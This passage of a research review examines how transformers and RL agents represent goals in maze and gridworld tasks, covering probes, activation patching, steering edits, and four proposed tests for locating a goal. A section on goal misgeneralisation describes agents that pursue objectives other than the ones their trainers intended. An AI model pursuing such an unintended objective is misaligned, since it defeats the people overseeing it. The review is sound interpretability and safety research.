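They then set the compass to a chosen direction before each move. Over up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction of travel differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1°. In a separate test, removing the compass cut the share of trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, for trips starting 18 to 32 moves away. Removing a random plane had no effect. More than 99% of moves stayed legal after the compass was removed, so the edit impaired the taxi's ability to head toward its destination but not its ability to follow the streets.

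This is strong evidence that a navigating transformer can use an internal goal direction, which makes Fang and Rajan's account more plausible. It is not evidence about their model, which has 3 layers instead of 48 and has to find its goal in a record. The compass also doesn't depend on a good map, since the taxi models trained on shortest paths have poor maps but a compass that responds to steering nearly as well, with errors of 23° to 26°.

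An angle doesn't give distance, so a model that steers by one also needs a signal for when to stop. TaxiGPT has a separate activation direction for being at the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues added it during rides that were still far from the destination, stopping became the model's top prediction in 98.3% of cases.

An angle is also an unusual goal representation because it changes as the agent moves, even though the goal stays in place. In Fang and Rajan's grids, patching could test whether an activation encodes the angle or the goal's location. Suppose in one run the agent is at (2,0) and the reward is at (2,2), directly to the right. A researcher copies an activation from this run into another run in the same grid, where the agent is at (2,4). The agent should go left if the activation encodes the location (2,2), but try to go right, into the edge of the grid, if it encodes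 the angle.

### Tagging the route in a tree

Fang and Rajan find a different strategy in tree mazes, where an angle is little use because the way to a nearby state may lead back through the root. As the model processes the record, it tags the stored transitions that lie on the route from the root to the reward. When choosing a move, it checks whether the current state is on the tagged route. If so, it follows the route towards the reward. Otherwise, it goes to the parent, the next state on the way back to the root.

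This rule always gives a shortest path, because from any state off the tagged route, the only way to the reward begins with a step to the parent. The model therefore never has to compare branches. For example, suppose the reward is at left-right-right-left-right-left, where each state is named by the turns that lead to it from the root. An agent at left-right-left has taken a wrong third turn, so it goes back to the parent, left-right. That state is on the tagged route, so the agent then turns right.

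Fang and Rajan support this account with tests of sufficiency, meaning whether the ingredients of the strategy are enough for the model to choose correctly. What these tests can show depends heavily on which states the agent is in. If the reward is at the end of a branch, only six of the other 126 states require a move away from the root. A model that always moved to the parent would be right in the other 120, or 95%, but would never reach the reward from the root. A sufficiency test therefore needs the six states on the route from the root to the reward to show that the tags help the model choose. The tests also don't show whether the tags are necessary.

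It is also unclear how three layers tag a six-step route. The tree-searching transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied climbs one edge per layer, and at that rate this model would get only halfway. The model might first encode each state's place in the tree. A later layer could then compare a stored state with the rewarded one and tag it if it is an ancestor of the rewarded state, without climbing the tree. The alignment that Fang and Rajan found across environments would make this comparison easier, but the explanation is untested.

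### Planning at the moment of choice, or before it

Fang and Rajan conclude that neither strategy is value-based learning or model-based planning, the two standard forms of reinforcement learning. A value-based agent learns how much reward to expect from each state or action and prefers those with the highest expected reward. A model-based agent uses a model of its environment to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

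*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer can learn a value-based method, one that updates each state's value from the value of the next. But simple updates like these spread a single reward slowly. If each of three layers did one round of updates, starting from zero, a reward in the corner of a 5 by 5 grid would affect only the 10 cells within three moves of it. An agent in any of the other 15 cells would get no guidance from the values. Fang and Rajan's model does well after one reward, which counts against this simple version, and they rejected the value-based account based on their own tests for values.

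A model with a map might still use values, computing them from each cell's distance to the reward instead of spreading them step by step. The tests might also have missed values represented in another form, just as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT missed its representation of the board. These objections are weaker for the tree, where the tagging rule explains the best move without any values.

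The claim about planning depends more on definitions. Fang and Rajan use "decision time" to mean the computation at the query token, which represents the current state and from which the model predicts its move. They found no step-by-step search there. They propose that the model does much of the computation at the tokens of the record, which they call memory tokens, and caches the results for use at the query token.

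In the tree, those cached results amount to a route to the reward. A program that worked out a route in advance, stored it and looked it up when needed would ordinarily count as having planned. Fang and Rajan's evidence is against planning at the moment of choice, but it doesn't rule out that the model plans earlier. This reading is less natural in the grid, because the model uses an angle there and has no sequence of moves to store.

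When attention runs only backwards, as in Lee and colleagues' design, a memory token can't contain information about later events. States that the agent saw only before it found the reward are therefore a useful test of whether the model relies on tags, because no tag at their tokens can depend on that reward. Similarly, if the reward moves near the end of the record, the earlier tags still lead to the old location. A model that relies on them should keep going there until it has travelled the new route, whereas one that searches at the query token could adapt at once.

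He and colleagues' system plans explicitly at the moment of choice. The transformer only predicts where a move leads, and an ordinary search program calls it repeatedly to find a route. In mazes with 19 locations, the system reached the goal 96.8% of the time. After the researchers added a wall, it still succeeded in 93% of cases by deleting outdated memories, exploring and searching again. The agent that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning succeeded in 72%.

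Language models may mix the two. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined path-finding among other tasks and found that predictions rely mostly on recent computation, although earlier parts of the text remain informative. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. One could measure the balance in Fang and Rajan's model by replacing the memory tokens' activations with those from a record with a different reward location, while leaving the query token's early activations unchanged. If the agent then went to the other location, the goal would be stored in the record before the model had to choose.

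## A general language model navigating grids

Nearly all the models described so far learned a single kind of task from scratch. Arghal and colleagues looked for similar representations in GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose, open-weight language model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it grids as text and asked for one move at a time.

### Moves in fully visible grids

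The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). At each step the model received the whole grid, with one token per cell, and an instruction to reach the target in as few steps as possible. The researchers made 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and ran the model 10 times on each.

The model chose optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Walls had a larger effect, reducing the figure from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the target. A model with a fixed habit, such as going right and down, would have failed these tests.

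The model did badly in trials where it could see only nearby cells. Both it and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked back into dead ends they had already seen. The main experiments therefore don't test whether the model can retain a map from earlier steps.

### A key with nothing to unlock

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the target and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs.

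The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that the association comes from the prompt, which describes how keys and doors work and emphasizes that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the test without these instructions, or with a meaningless object in place of the key, would help distinguish the two explanations.

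The 67.3% is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the model takes the same path when there is no key. The model succeeded less often with the key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance.

### Decoding the grid from three tokens

The researchers recorded the residual stream for the probes at the last three tokens before the model started reasoning. These tokens are the same for every grid, like the marker that opens the path in a maze prompt.

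A single probe handled all the cells. It received the activation together with the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell was the agent, the target, a wall, open, or padding outside a small grid. With a hidden layer, the probe labelled up to 75.7% of cells correctly. The paper gives 39.1% for a linear probe on the same 11 by 11 grids, but the poster by Arghal and colleagues places that figure at 15 by 15:

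| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells correct, nonlinear probe | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Cells correct, linear probe | 20.3% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| Real targets labelled "target" (recall) | 99% | 93% | 83% | 94% | 87% |
| "Target" labels that are correct (precision) | 30% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| Most probable target cell is correct | 80% | 52% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

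The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a simple guess that uses no activations may do better. If the outer ring is always wall, as in the paper's example grids, guessing "wall" on the ring and "open" inside would be right for about 98% of cells in an open 11 by 11 room and about 72% in the densest maze. The average over the densities would be roughly 85%, ten points better than the nonlinear probe.

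The probe does worse than this guess partly because of how the researchers trained it. They repeated the rare cell types until every type was equally common, which encourages the probe to label too many cells as the target. With 87% recall and 7% precision, it marks about 12 cells as the target on a 15 by 15 grid. Arghal and colleagues take this imprecision as a sign that the model represents the grid coarsely, but the training would exaggerate any imprecision in the model's representation.

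The most probable target cell is better evidence. At every grid size, it was on average less than two cells from the real target, counting rows plus columns. Always guessing the centre of a 15 by 15 grid would miss by about 6.5 cells on average if targets were spread evenly. The target's approximate location is therefore clearly decodable.

After the model had written its reasoning, the nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and its recall for the target fell from 83% to 56%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the grid to choosing a move. The model can still attend to the grid in the prompt, but the probe can read less information about it from the later tokens, possibly because the model no longer needs that information there.

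### Why the linear probe had to fail

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The paper does not consider a problem that follows from the linear probe's own formula. For each cell type *c*, the probe computes a score

$$s_c(h, x, y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c,$$

where *h* is the activation and (*x*, *y*) are the cell's coordinates. Within one grid, *h* is the same for every cell, so it raises or lowers a type's score by the same amount everywhere. The score for "target" therefore ranks the cells in the same order in every grid, always with a corner first (or tied for first), whatever the activation contains.

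The label is the highest-scoring type, which gives the activation only a little more influence. A straight line divides any two types, and the activation can shift this line but not rotate it. With five types, the decoded grid therefore consists of at most five solid blocks with straight edges. The activation could move a "target" block, but only by filling the rest of the grid with a few blocks of other types.

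Such a probe can't distinguish the outer wall from the cells inside it, because if it labels all four corners "wall", it must give every other cell in the grid the same label. It would fail this way even if the activation encoded each cell's type linearly. The nonlinear probe can use the activation differently at different coordinates, so its advantage is weak evidence about how the model encodes the grid.

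A fair linear test gives each cell its own directions, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for the walls of their mazes:

$$s_{c,x,y}(h) = w_{c,x,y} \cdot h + d_{c,x,y}$$

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained probes of this kind on the same model. Their grids were 5 by 5, and walls were revealed only as the model reached neighbouring cells. From the last token of the prompt alone, a linear probe correctly classified 96.28% of cells as free, blocked or not yet seen, and got the whole map right 72.18% of the time. A baseline that always chose each position's most common label got about 61% of cells right and never got a whole map right. If the probe's errors were independent across cells, it would get only about 39% of whole maps right, so the errors are concentrated in some of the maps.

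These grids are smaller than those of Arghal and colleagues, and the prompt lists the known cells by their coordinates, which may make the map easier to decode. No one has run the fair test on the larger grids. But another probe in the original study also suggests that the coordinates caused the problem. When Arghal and colleagues decoded the number of steps to the target, which doesn't require coordinates as input, the linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. Before reasoning, it explained 42% of the variance, compared with 40% for the nonlinear probe, although its average error was slightly larger (3.40 steps against 3.16).

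*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) also used a linear readout, with a separate output for each cell, to decode the positions of the agent and the target from Llama-3.1-8B on open 5 by 5 grids. The readout beat a shuffled control at every layer for all six text formats of the grid. But a readout trained on one format did much worse on the others, so most of what it decoded was specific to the format.

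*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports linear representations of object positions. The signal can be much weaker in other tasks. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), linear probes for the final position after a list of moves explained at most 46% of the variance. In English, they explained about 40% for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, although Qwen answered 62% of the questions correctly and Llama only 2%.

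### Wrong moves that suit the decoded grid

A wrong move may be sensible if the model has the wrong map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues took the decoded grid at each step, kept only the most probable agent and target cells, and computed the best moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. This share ranged from 88.4% at a density of 0.2 to 37.4% in mazes. They attribute a substantial part of the model's failures to an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

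This figure needs a baseline. In an open room, two of the four moves are optimal unless the agent is in line with the target, so a wrong move would look optimal about half the time even on an unrelated map. Repeating the calculation with a grid decoded from a different run would provide that baseline.

Moves that were right in the real grid but wrong in the decoded one were also common. They made up about 8.6% of all moves on 7 by 7 grids, while about 1.3% were wrong in the real grid but right in the decoded one. On 15 by 15 grids, both figures were about 13%. If the decoded grid captured the model's mistaken beliefs, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does, but it did not at any grid size.

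Arghal and colleagues got higher scores when they counted a move as correct if it was optimal for any of several likely agent and target cells. Adding candidate cells would make more moves count as correct even if the cells were random, so this result also needs a control.

Luo and colleagues found errors that a mistaken map is unlikely to explain. They trained a linear readout to predict the distance to the target after each of the four moves. For GPT-OSS-20B, the readout ranked the best move first in 99.7% of decisions, but the model chose a worse move in 37.7%. In nearly all of these errors, the best move was decodable before the model began to reason.

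The readout may compute part of the answer itself, since the positions and known walls are also decodable. However, it did well even where a wall forced a detour and straight-line distance gave the wrong answer. On these small grids, at least, the model often chooses badly even though it has the information it needs.

### Decoding several moves ahead

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. They trained a small transformer on activations from 3,000 runs to predict all ten at once, so that later predictions could not build on earlier ones. The best version, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it. The pre-reasoning activations worked better for longer sequences. With them, the transformer predicted all of the first five moves correctly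 in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because a route often continues in the same direction. Suppose the decoder could read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and predicted that move at every step. If each move repeated the last one 65% of the time, the decoder would get five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Predicting all the moves at once doesn't prevent this shortcut. Scoring only routes that turn within the first few moves would give better evidence of a plan.

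The first move also became easier to decode after reasoning, which is less surprising. The researchers note elsewhere in the paper that the model has usually settled on its answer by then, so the later tokens can copy the move from the written reasoning.

### Edits at one layer and at every layer

Arghal and colleagues patched activations between pairs of 7 by 7 grids to find out what the model uses to choose a move. The two grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the target and had no optimal move in common, and the model moved correctly in both. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In control pairs, where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

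The successful patches reveal little about where the model represents the target. Replacing the activations of every grid token at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The final activation at the token just before the action determines the prediction, so replacing it necessarily changes the prediction to match. The failed patches are more informative, but they cover only three layers, and the model may have already copied the relevant information to other tokens by those layers.

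Luo and colleagues changed the model's moves by editing its activation at one layer. They recorded how the activation at the last prompt token changed when a single cell switched from free to blocked, and learned which changes went with different distances to the target. They then added the change that should favour the best move. In 100 test grids, success rose from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B. Edits along the probe's directions had less consistent effects, much as Beckmann and colleagues found in TaxiGPT.

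The edit's strength may partly explain the contrast with patching. For GPT-OSS-20B, the edit is equivalent to changing the difference between two moves' distances by four steps, whereas opposite moves in an open grid normally differ by two. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the readout's best valid move. If they did this only in the edited runs, some of the six-point gain came from the replacement. Either way, the edit promotes one move over another, and a model could respond to it without representing the target.

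Removing individual units has been less effective. Martorell found 286 units in Llama-3.1-8B whose activity correlated, in all six text formats, with whether a move was correct. Silencing them lowered the success rate only slightly, from 59% to 55%. For one format, 59.7% of the units examined correlated with correct moves, and when these were silenced the model could no longer answer coherently. Because so many units correlate with correct moves in this model, the correlation doesn't show which ones are necessary for navigation.

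### The same maze in two formats

Other researchers have looked for spatial models by studying behaviour alone. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* gave four language models from 2025 the same mazes both as a list of connections and as a grid of characters for walls and open cells. There were 50 mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, with the start and target in opposite corners. The table shows the share of correct paths when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

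| Model | 5 by 5, list | 5 by 5, drawn | 9 by 9, list | 9 by 9, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Without a request for reasoning, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5 by 5 mazes from the list. The paper concludes that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust spatial world model.

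The scores for drawn mazes may instead reflect unsolvable or badly drawn test mazes. The drawn example in the paper has no route to the target, because walls fill both cells next to it. This could just be a careless illustration, but the four models' scores on drawn mazes are also suspiciously close, as flawed mazes would cause, while their scores on lists vary widely. Scoring is a problem in both formats, because the mazes contain loops and a path counts as correct only if it exactly matches one stored solution, even when another path is equally short.

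In a second test, the models answered four true-or-false questions about distances in a maze, and the last question was identical to the first. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the answer again when the question was repeated. The paper interprets this as a failure to build up spatial knowledge, but a program with a perfect map might also recompute a distance each time. Claude-Haiku-4.5 referred back to its earlier answer, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

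A third test used three questions about the corners and centre of a maze to check whether earlier answers helped with the last one. For every model, accuracy on the last question differed from the average of the first two by less than three percentage points. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to 4% on 9 by 9 mazes, far below guessing, and its explanations for different questions had nearly identical wording. Missing or cut-off answers seem a more likely cause of the low accuracy than poor spatial reasoning.

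Martorell's comparison of formats is easier to interpret because the grids have no walls and any route to the target counts as a success. Llama-3.1-8B reached the target in 66% of trials with coordinates in JSON, a structured text format, but in only 30% with a grid drawn in symbols. The two largest models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, succeeded in at least 74% of trials in every format, and the largest reached 98% with JSON coordinates. So a model's dependence on one format can shrink as it becomes more capable.

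## What these models can test about finding goals

In studies of mazes and gridworlds, "goal" can mean at least three things: a target stated in the input, a requested return, or an objective that training has fixed in the weights. A method that locates a stated target may not help find a learned objective, so it matters which kind of goal each study looked for.

### Three meanings of "goal"

A stated target is a cell or object named in the input, so it can change between episodes while the weights stay the same. The maze solvers have stated targets, as does TaxiGPT, whose prompt gives the destination. Both of Bloom's Decision Transformers receive a requested return, which is also an input but is a score rather than a place. MemoryDT's instruction object also serves as a kind of stated target.

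An objective fixed in the weights is the rule a model uses to turn such inputs into behaviour. For a maze solver, it might be "end the path at the cell between the two target markers". For MemoryDT, it might be "go to the matching object if the return is high and to the other object if the return is zero". Nobody writes this rule down during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

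The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* is harder to classify because it has to infer where the reward is. But the location still comes from the input, so it is closer to a stated target than to a learned objective. The weights supply the rule, which is to go wherever the record in the input shows a reward. A record with two rewards of different sizes would test whether that rule is "go to the largest reward" or "go to the latest reward", which produce the same moves when there is only one.

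### When the learned objective is not the intended one

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn a different objective from the one its trainers rewarded. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Their agents were image-processing convolutional networks trained by reinforcement learning.

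One agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of randomly generated mazes. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

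Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually counted for more than colour in similar networks trained with the same algorithm. Knowing the architecture is evidently not enough to predict which cue an agent will follow.

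To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path *τ*. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*. In the other, it is following an arbitrary fixed policy *d*:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here *η* is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. In a small gridworld, the comparison gave a 99.99% probability that a policy walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere.

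The text-based maze solvers have had little opportunity to misgeneralise in this way. Their training mazes have targets in random places, so they could not learn to head for a particular corner instead of the target. But "end on the target" and "reach the target by a legal path" always coincided in training, and on larger mazes Jirpy often ended on the target without taking a legal path. That is partly a failure of ability, so it does not fit the definition neatly.

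### What behaviour can settle

If every training maze had its target at (2,0), a model that reads the target and a model that always walks to the bottom left cell would produce identical paths, so their training behaviour could not distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the general point that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) can derive only bounds on what an agent will do somewhere new from its past behaviour, even when they assume that it acts on a world model.

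These limits apply when an observer has to work with whatever behaviour is available. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify the goal under strong assumptions, including an optimal agent and an experimenter who can design its environments. A maze researcher is close to that position, and can move the target away from the corner and see where the agent goes. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to check an interpretability result about a toy model's goal. The challenge for interpretability is to identify the goal before anyone runs the behavioural test, because for a more capable system that test may be dangerous or impossible to arrange.

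Inspecting a model's internals can also give a misleading picture of its goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on them. This would suggest that the agent's goal is to be at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there.

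### A convolutional network that edits partly redirect

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal inside one of the cheese-seeking agents. The agent was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent therefore seems to have two objectives, and the maze affects which one it pursues.

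About halfway through the network, activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly overlays the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carry the cheese's location but also something else.

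Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for the moves along the direct path. This per-move probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, although it could still deviate and recover.

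The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The agent was also still drawn to the corner after the edits, as one would expect if the edits changed only one of its two objectives.

### Retargeting the search

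Much of the interest in such edits comes from "retargeting the search", a proposal by John Wentworth in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal is to find the AI's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve things, and make that concept the search's goal. Wentworth assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and has developed a general-purpose search that takes its goal as an input. A researcher could then overwrite the goal without rebuilding the rest.

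Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since aiming it at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Choosing the right target would remain an unsolved problem, but the method would remove the gap between the chosen objective and the learned one if its assumptions held.

The main dispute in the comments on the post is whether such a slot would exist. One commenter argued that efficient search depends on goal-specific heuristics, so changing the goal would leave the wrong heuristics in place. Wentworth replied that in a maze, the straight-line distance ignoring walls is a useful guide for any start and target. Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose heuristics for winning would help little in maximising its number of pawns.

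Some of these toy models may store a goal in one place where it can be overwritten, while others may not. Brinkmann's tree-searching transformer climbs from whatever leaf it is given, so overwriting that starting node early enough should redirect the whole search. In Fang and Rajan's tree mazes, the model tags a route across many stored transitions, so a researcher would have to retag the route. Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent may circle the room until the goal square appears, in which case it has no stored goal location to overwrite.

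Even when a toy model stores its goal in a single slot, this may be a result of the task. A maze prompt gives the target as one token in a fixed place, and the model has to carry that token's information to where it chooses moves. Locating that information inside the model is useful practice, but it is weak evidence that a system whose prompt contains no target would store its goal in one place.

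Two projects looked more directly for a learned objective. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes an agent in a 4 by 4 gridworld whose training alternated between rewarding blue keys and purple ones. By the end of most phases, the agent earned an average return of 0.9 to 0.95, and it switched much faster than it could have learned from scratch. The author thought this suggested a modular goal and planned to find and edit it, but the post ends before that step. The agent could also have switched quickly because it had learned to approach both keys and needed only a small adjustment to its preference.

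*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) got further, with a transformer of about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a 2D game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Linear probes predicted what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. Steering along the probes' directions failed. The author then trained copies of the agent on new objectives, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy.

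The small number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retraining heavily penalised changes to the weights, which encouraged a sparse solution. The author concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and sees no sign of a common mechanism that could serve any goal.

### Four tests for a located goal

These attempts fail or fall short in different ways. A convincing claim to have located a goal should pass four tests:

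1. **A probe decodes the goal better than a fair baseline.** The baseline could be the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. If the prompt states the target, a probe on the raw input succeeds trivially, so this test is most useful when the model has to infer the goal or choose between goals.
2. **An edit sends the model competently to a new target that the researcher chose.** This requires a full rollout with several turns, because a single changed move could come from an edit to the move itself.
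3. **The edit leaves the map intact.** The model should still avoid walls, and edits to connections should still work.
4. **The result holds outside the training distribution.** Otherwise the researcher may have found a cue that happens to accompany the goal.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) has a useful design for the second test. A policy is trained only to reach a goal square, which it can do by two routes. The researchers then try to steer which route it takes, so they can tell a changed preference from a damaged ability to reach the goal. For the fourth test, Spies and colleagues trained their models, Stan and Terry, on mazes of up to 6 by 6 cells inside a 7 by 7 lattice. The training data included every coordinate of a 7 by 7 maze but no full maze of that size.

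In the table, "partly" means that the result holds only in some cases or lacks an important control.

| Model | Candidate goal | Decodable beyond a fair baseline | Edit leads to a chosen target | Map intact | Holds outside training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solvers of Ivanitskiy and colleagues and Spies and colleagues | Target cell | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tree solver of Brinkmann and colleagues | Target leaf | Partly: no untrained network | Untested | Untested | Untested |
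| Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent | Goal square | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| MemoryDT | Instruction object | Untested | Partly: reverses most turns | Untested | Untested |
| Subgoal model of Kobayashi and colleagues | Current subgoal | Partly: baseline unclear | Yes, with specially trained edits | Partly: still gets past walls | Partly: new orders of subgoals |
| Fang and Rajan's model | Angle to the reward | Partly: may reflect the next move | Untested | Untested | Untested |
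| TaxiGPT | Direction of the destination | Partly: may reflect the next move | Partly: sets a direction only | Yes: moves stay legal | Untested |
| GPT-OSS-20B, in Arghal and colleagues | Target cell | Partly: approximate location | No, at any single layer tried | Untested | Untested |
| Craftax agent | Next thing to do | No | Only by changing weights | Untested | Untested |
| Network of Mini and colleagues | Cheese location | Untested: found by eye | Partly | Untested | Partly |

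The maze solvers have some of the best-studied maps, but their row is empty because the edits changed connections, not the target. Kobayashi's model comes closest to passing, although its edits may add a signal that the model does not normally produce.

Many of the gaps would take little work to fill. For example, Terry's connection features are already known, so a researcher could patch the target from one maze into another, let the model finish its path, and then switch on a connection to see whether the redirected path takes the shortcut. That experiment would cover the second and third tests, and repeating it on 7 by 7 mazes would cover the fourth.

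### The case for toy models

The argument for studying goals in such small models has four premises, and each has a weak point.

Every maze has a known target and a known shortest path, so the researcher knows the right answer to the task. The model may still have learned a different goal, as cases of goal misgeneralisation show. In a toy environment, the researcher can check this by experiment. With an 8 by 8 maze and two objects, it takes minutes to see which one an agent usually heads for.

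Researchers have full access to these models, but small size helps them more. MemoryDT's standard task has only four combinations of instruction object and layout, so a researcher can check an explanation against all of them. Researchers also have full access to GPT-OSS-20B, and MemoryDT's circuits remain unexplained even though anyone can download the model.

**Toy models take little compute to retrain, so researchers can check whether a result holds across many of them.** Brown and Young trained 298 agents, and the blue and purple key project repeated its training with ten random seeds. But most of these studies examined one or two models, often chosen for their performance, like Stan and Terry, or for ease of interpretation, like Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent. A mechanism found in the model that performs best or is easiest to interpret may be rare among the others.

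The weakest premise is that the findings carry over to larger systems. A 7 by 7 lattice has 49 possible targets, each with its own token, while a language model may pursue goals that no single token describes. Most toy models also copy their goal from the input, as discussed above. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* counters that models like MemoryDT resemble language models in relevant ways, since both are transformers that learn to predict the next token from recorded data, and users have to steer both towards the desired behaviour.

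That resemblance is too loose to show that a circuit found in MemoryDT exists in a language model. Methods are more likely to transfer than circuits. If a technique for reading goals gives wrong answers on a 49-cell maze, where the answers are easy to check, there is little reason to rely on it in settings where they can't be checked. Success on the maze is weaker evidence because the test is easy, so toy models are more useful for ruling methods out than for confirming that they work elsewhere.

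### A stronger test

A harder experiment would give a maze transformer a learned objective that nobody knows in advance. Each prompt would name a target cell and, in a separate entry, a flagged cell. During training, the two would always be the same cell. At test they would differ, and the model would have to go to one or the other. Before the test, an analyst would study the model's internals and predict which cell it would go to.

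A flag suits this purpose better than a fixed corner because the flag and target can move over the whole grid together. If all targets were in one corner, the model would never learn to reach the rest of the maze, and a failure in testing might only reflect a lack of practice there.

The experiment needs many models that do not all follow the same cue, or an analyst could succeed by always giving the same answer. Hiding one of the two entries in some training mazes would push models towards the other without ever showing them a conflict. Changing the training method could also affect which cue they follow. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that standard training on randomly varied gridworlds produced goal misgeneralisation, while methods that select environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return were more robust to it. With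 20 models, half following each cue, an analyst who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

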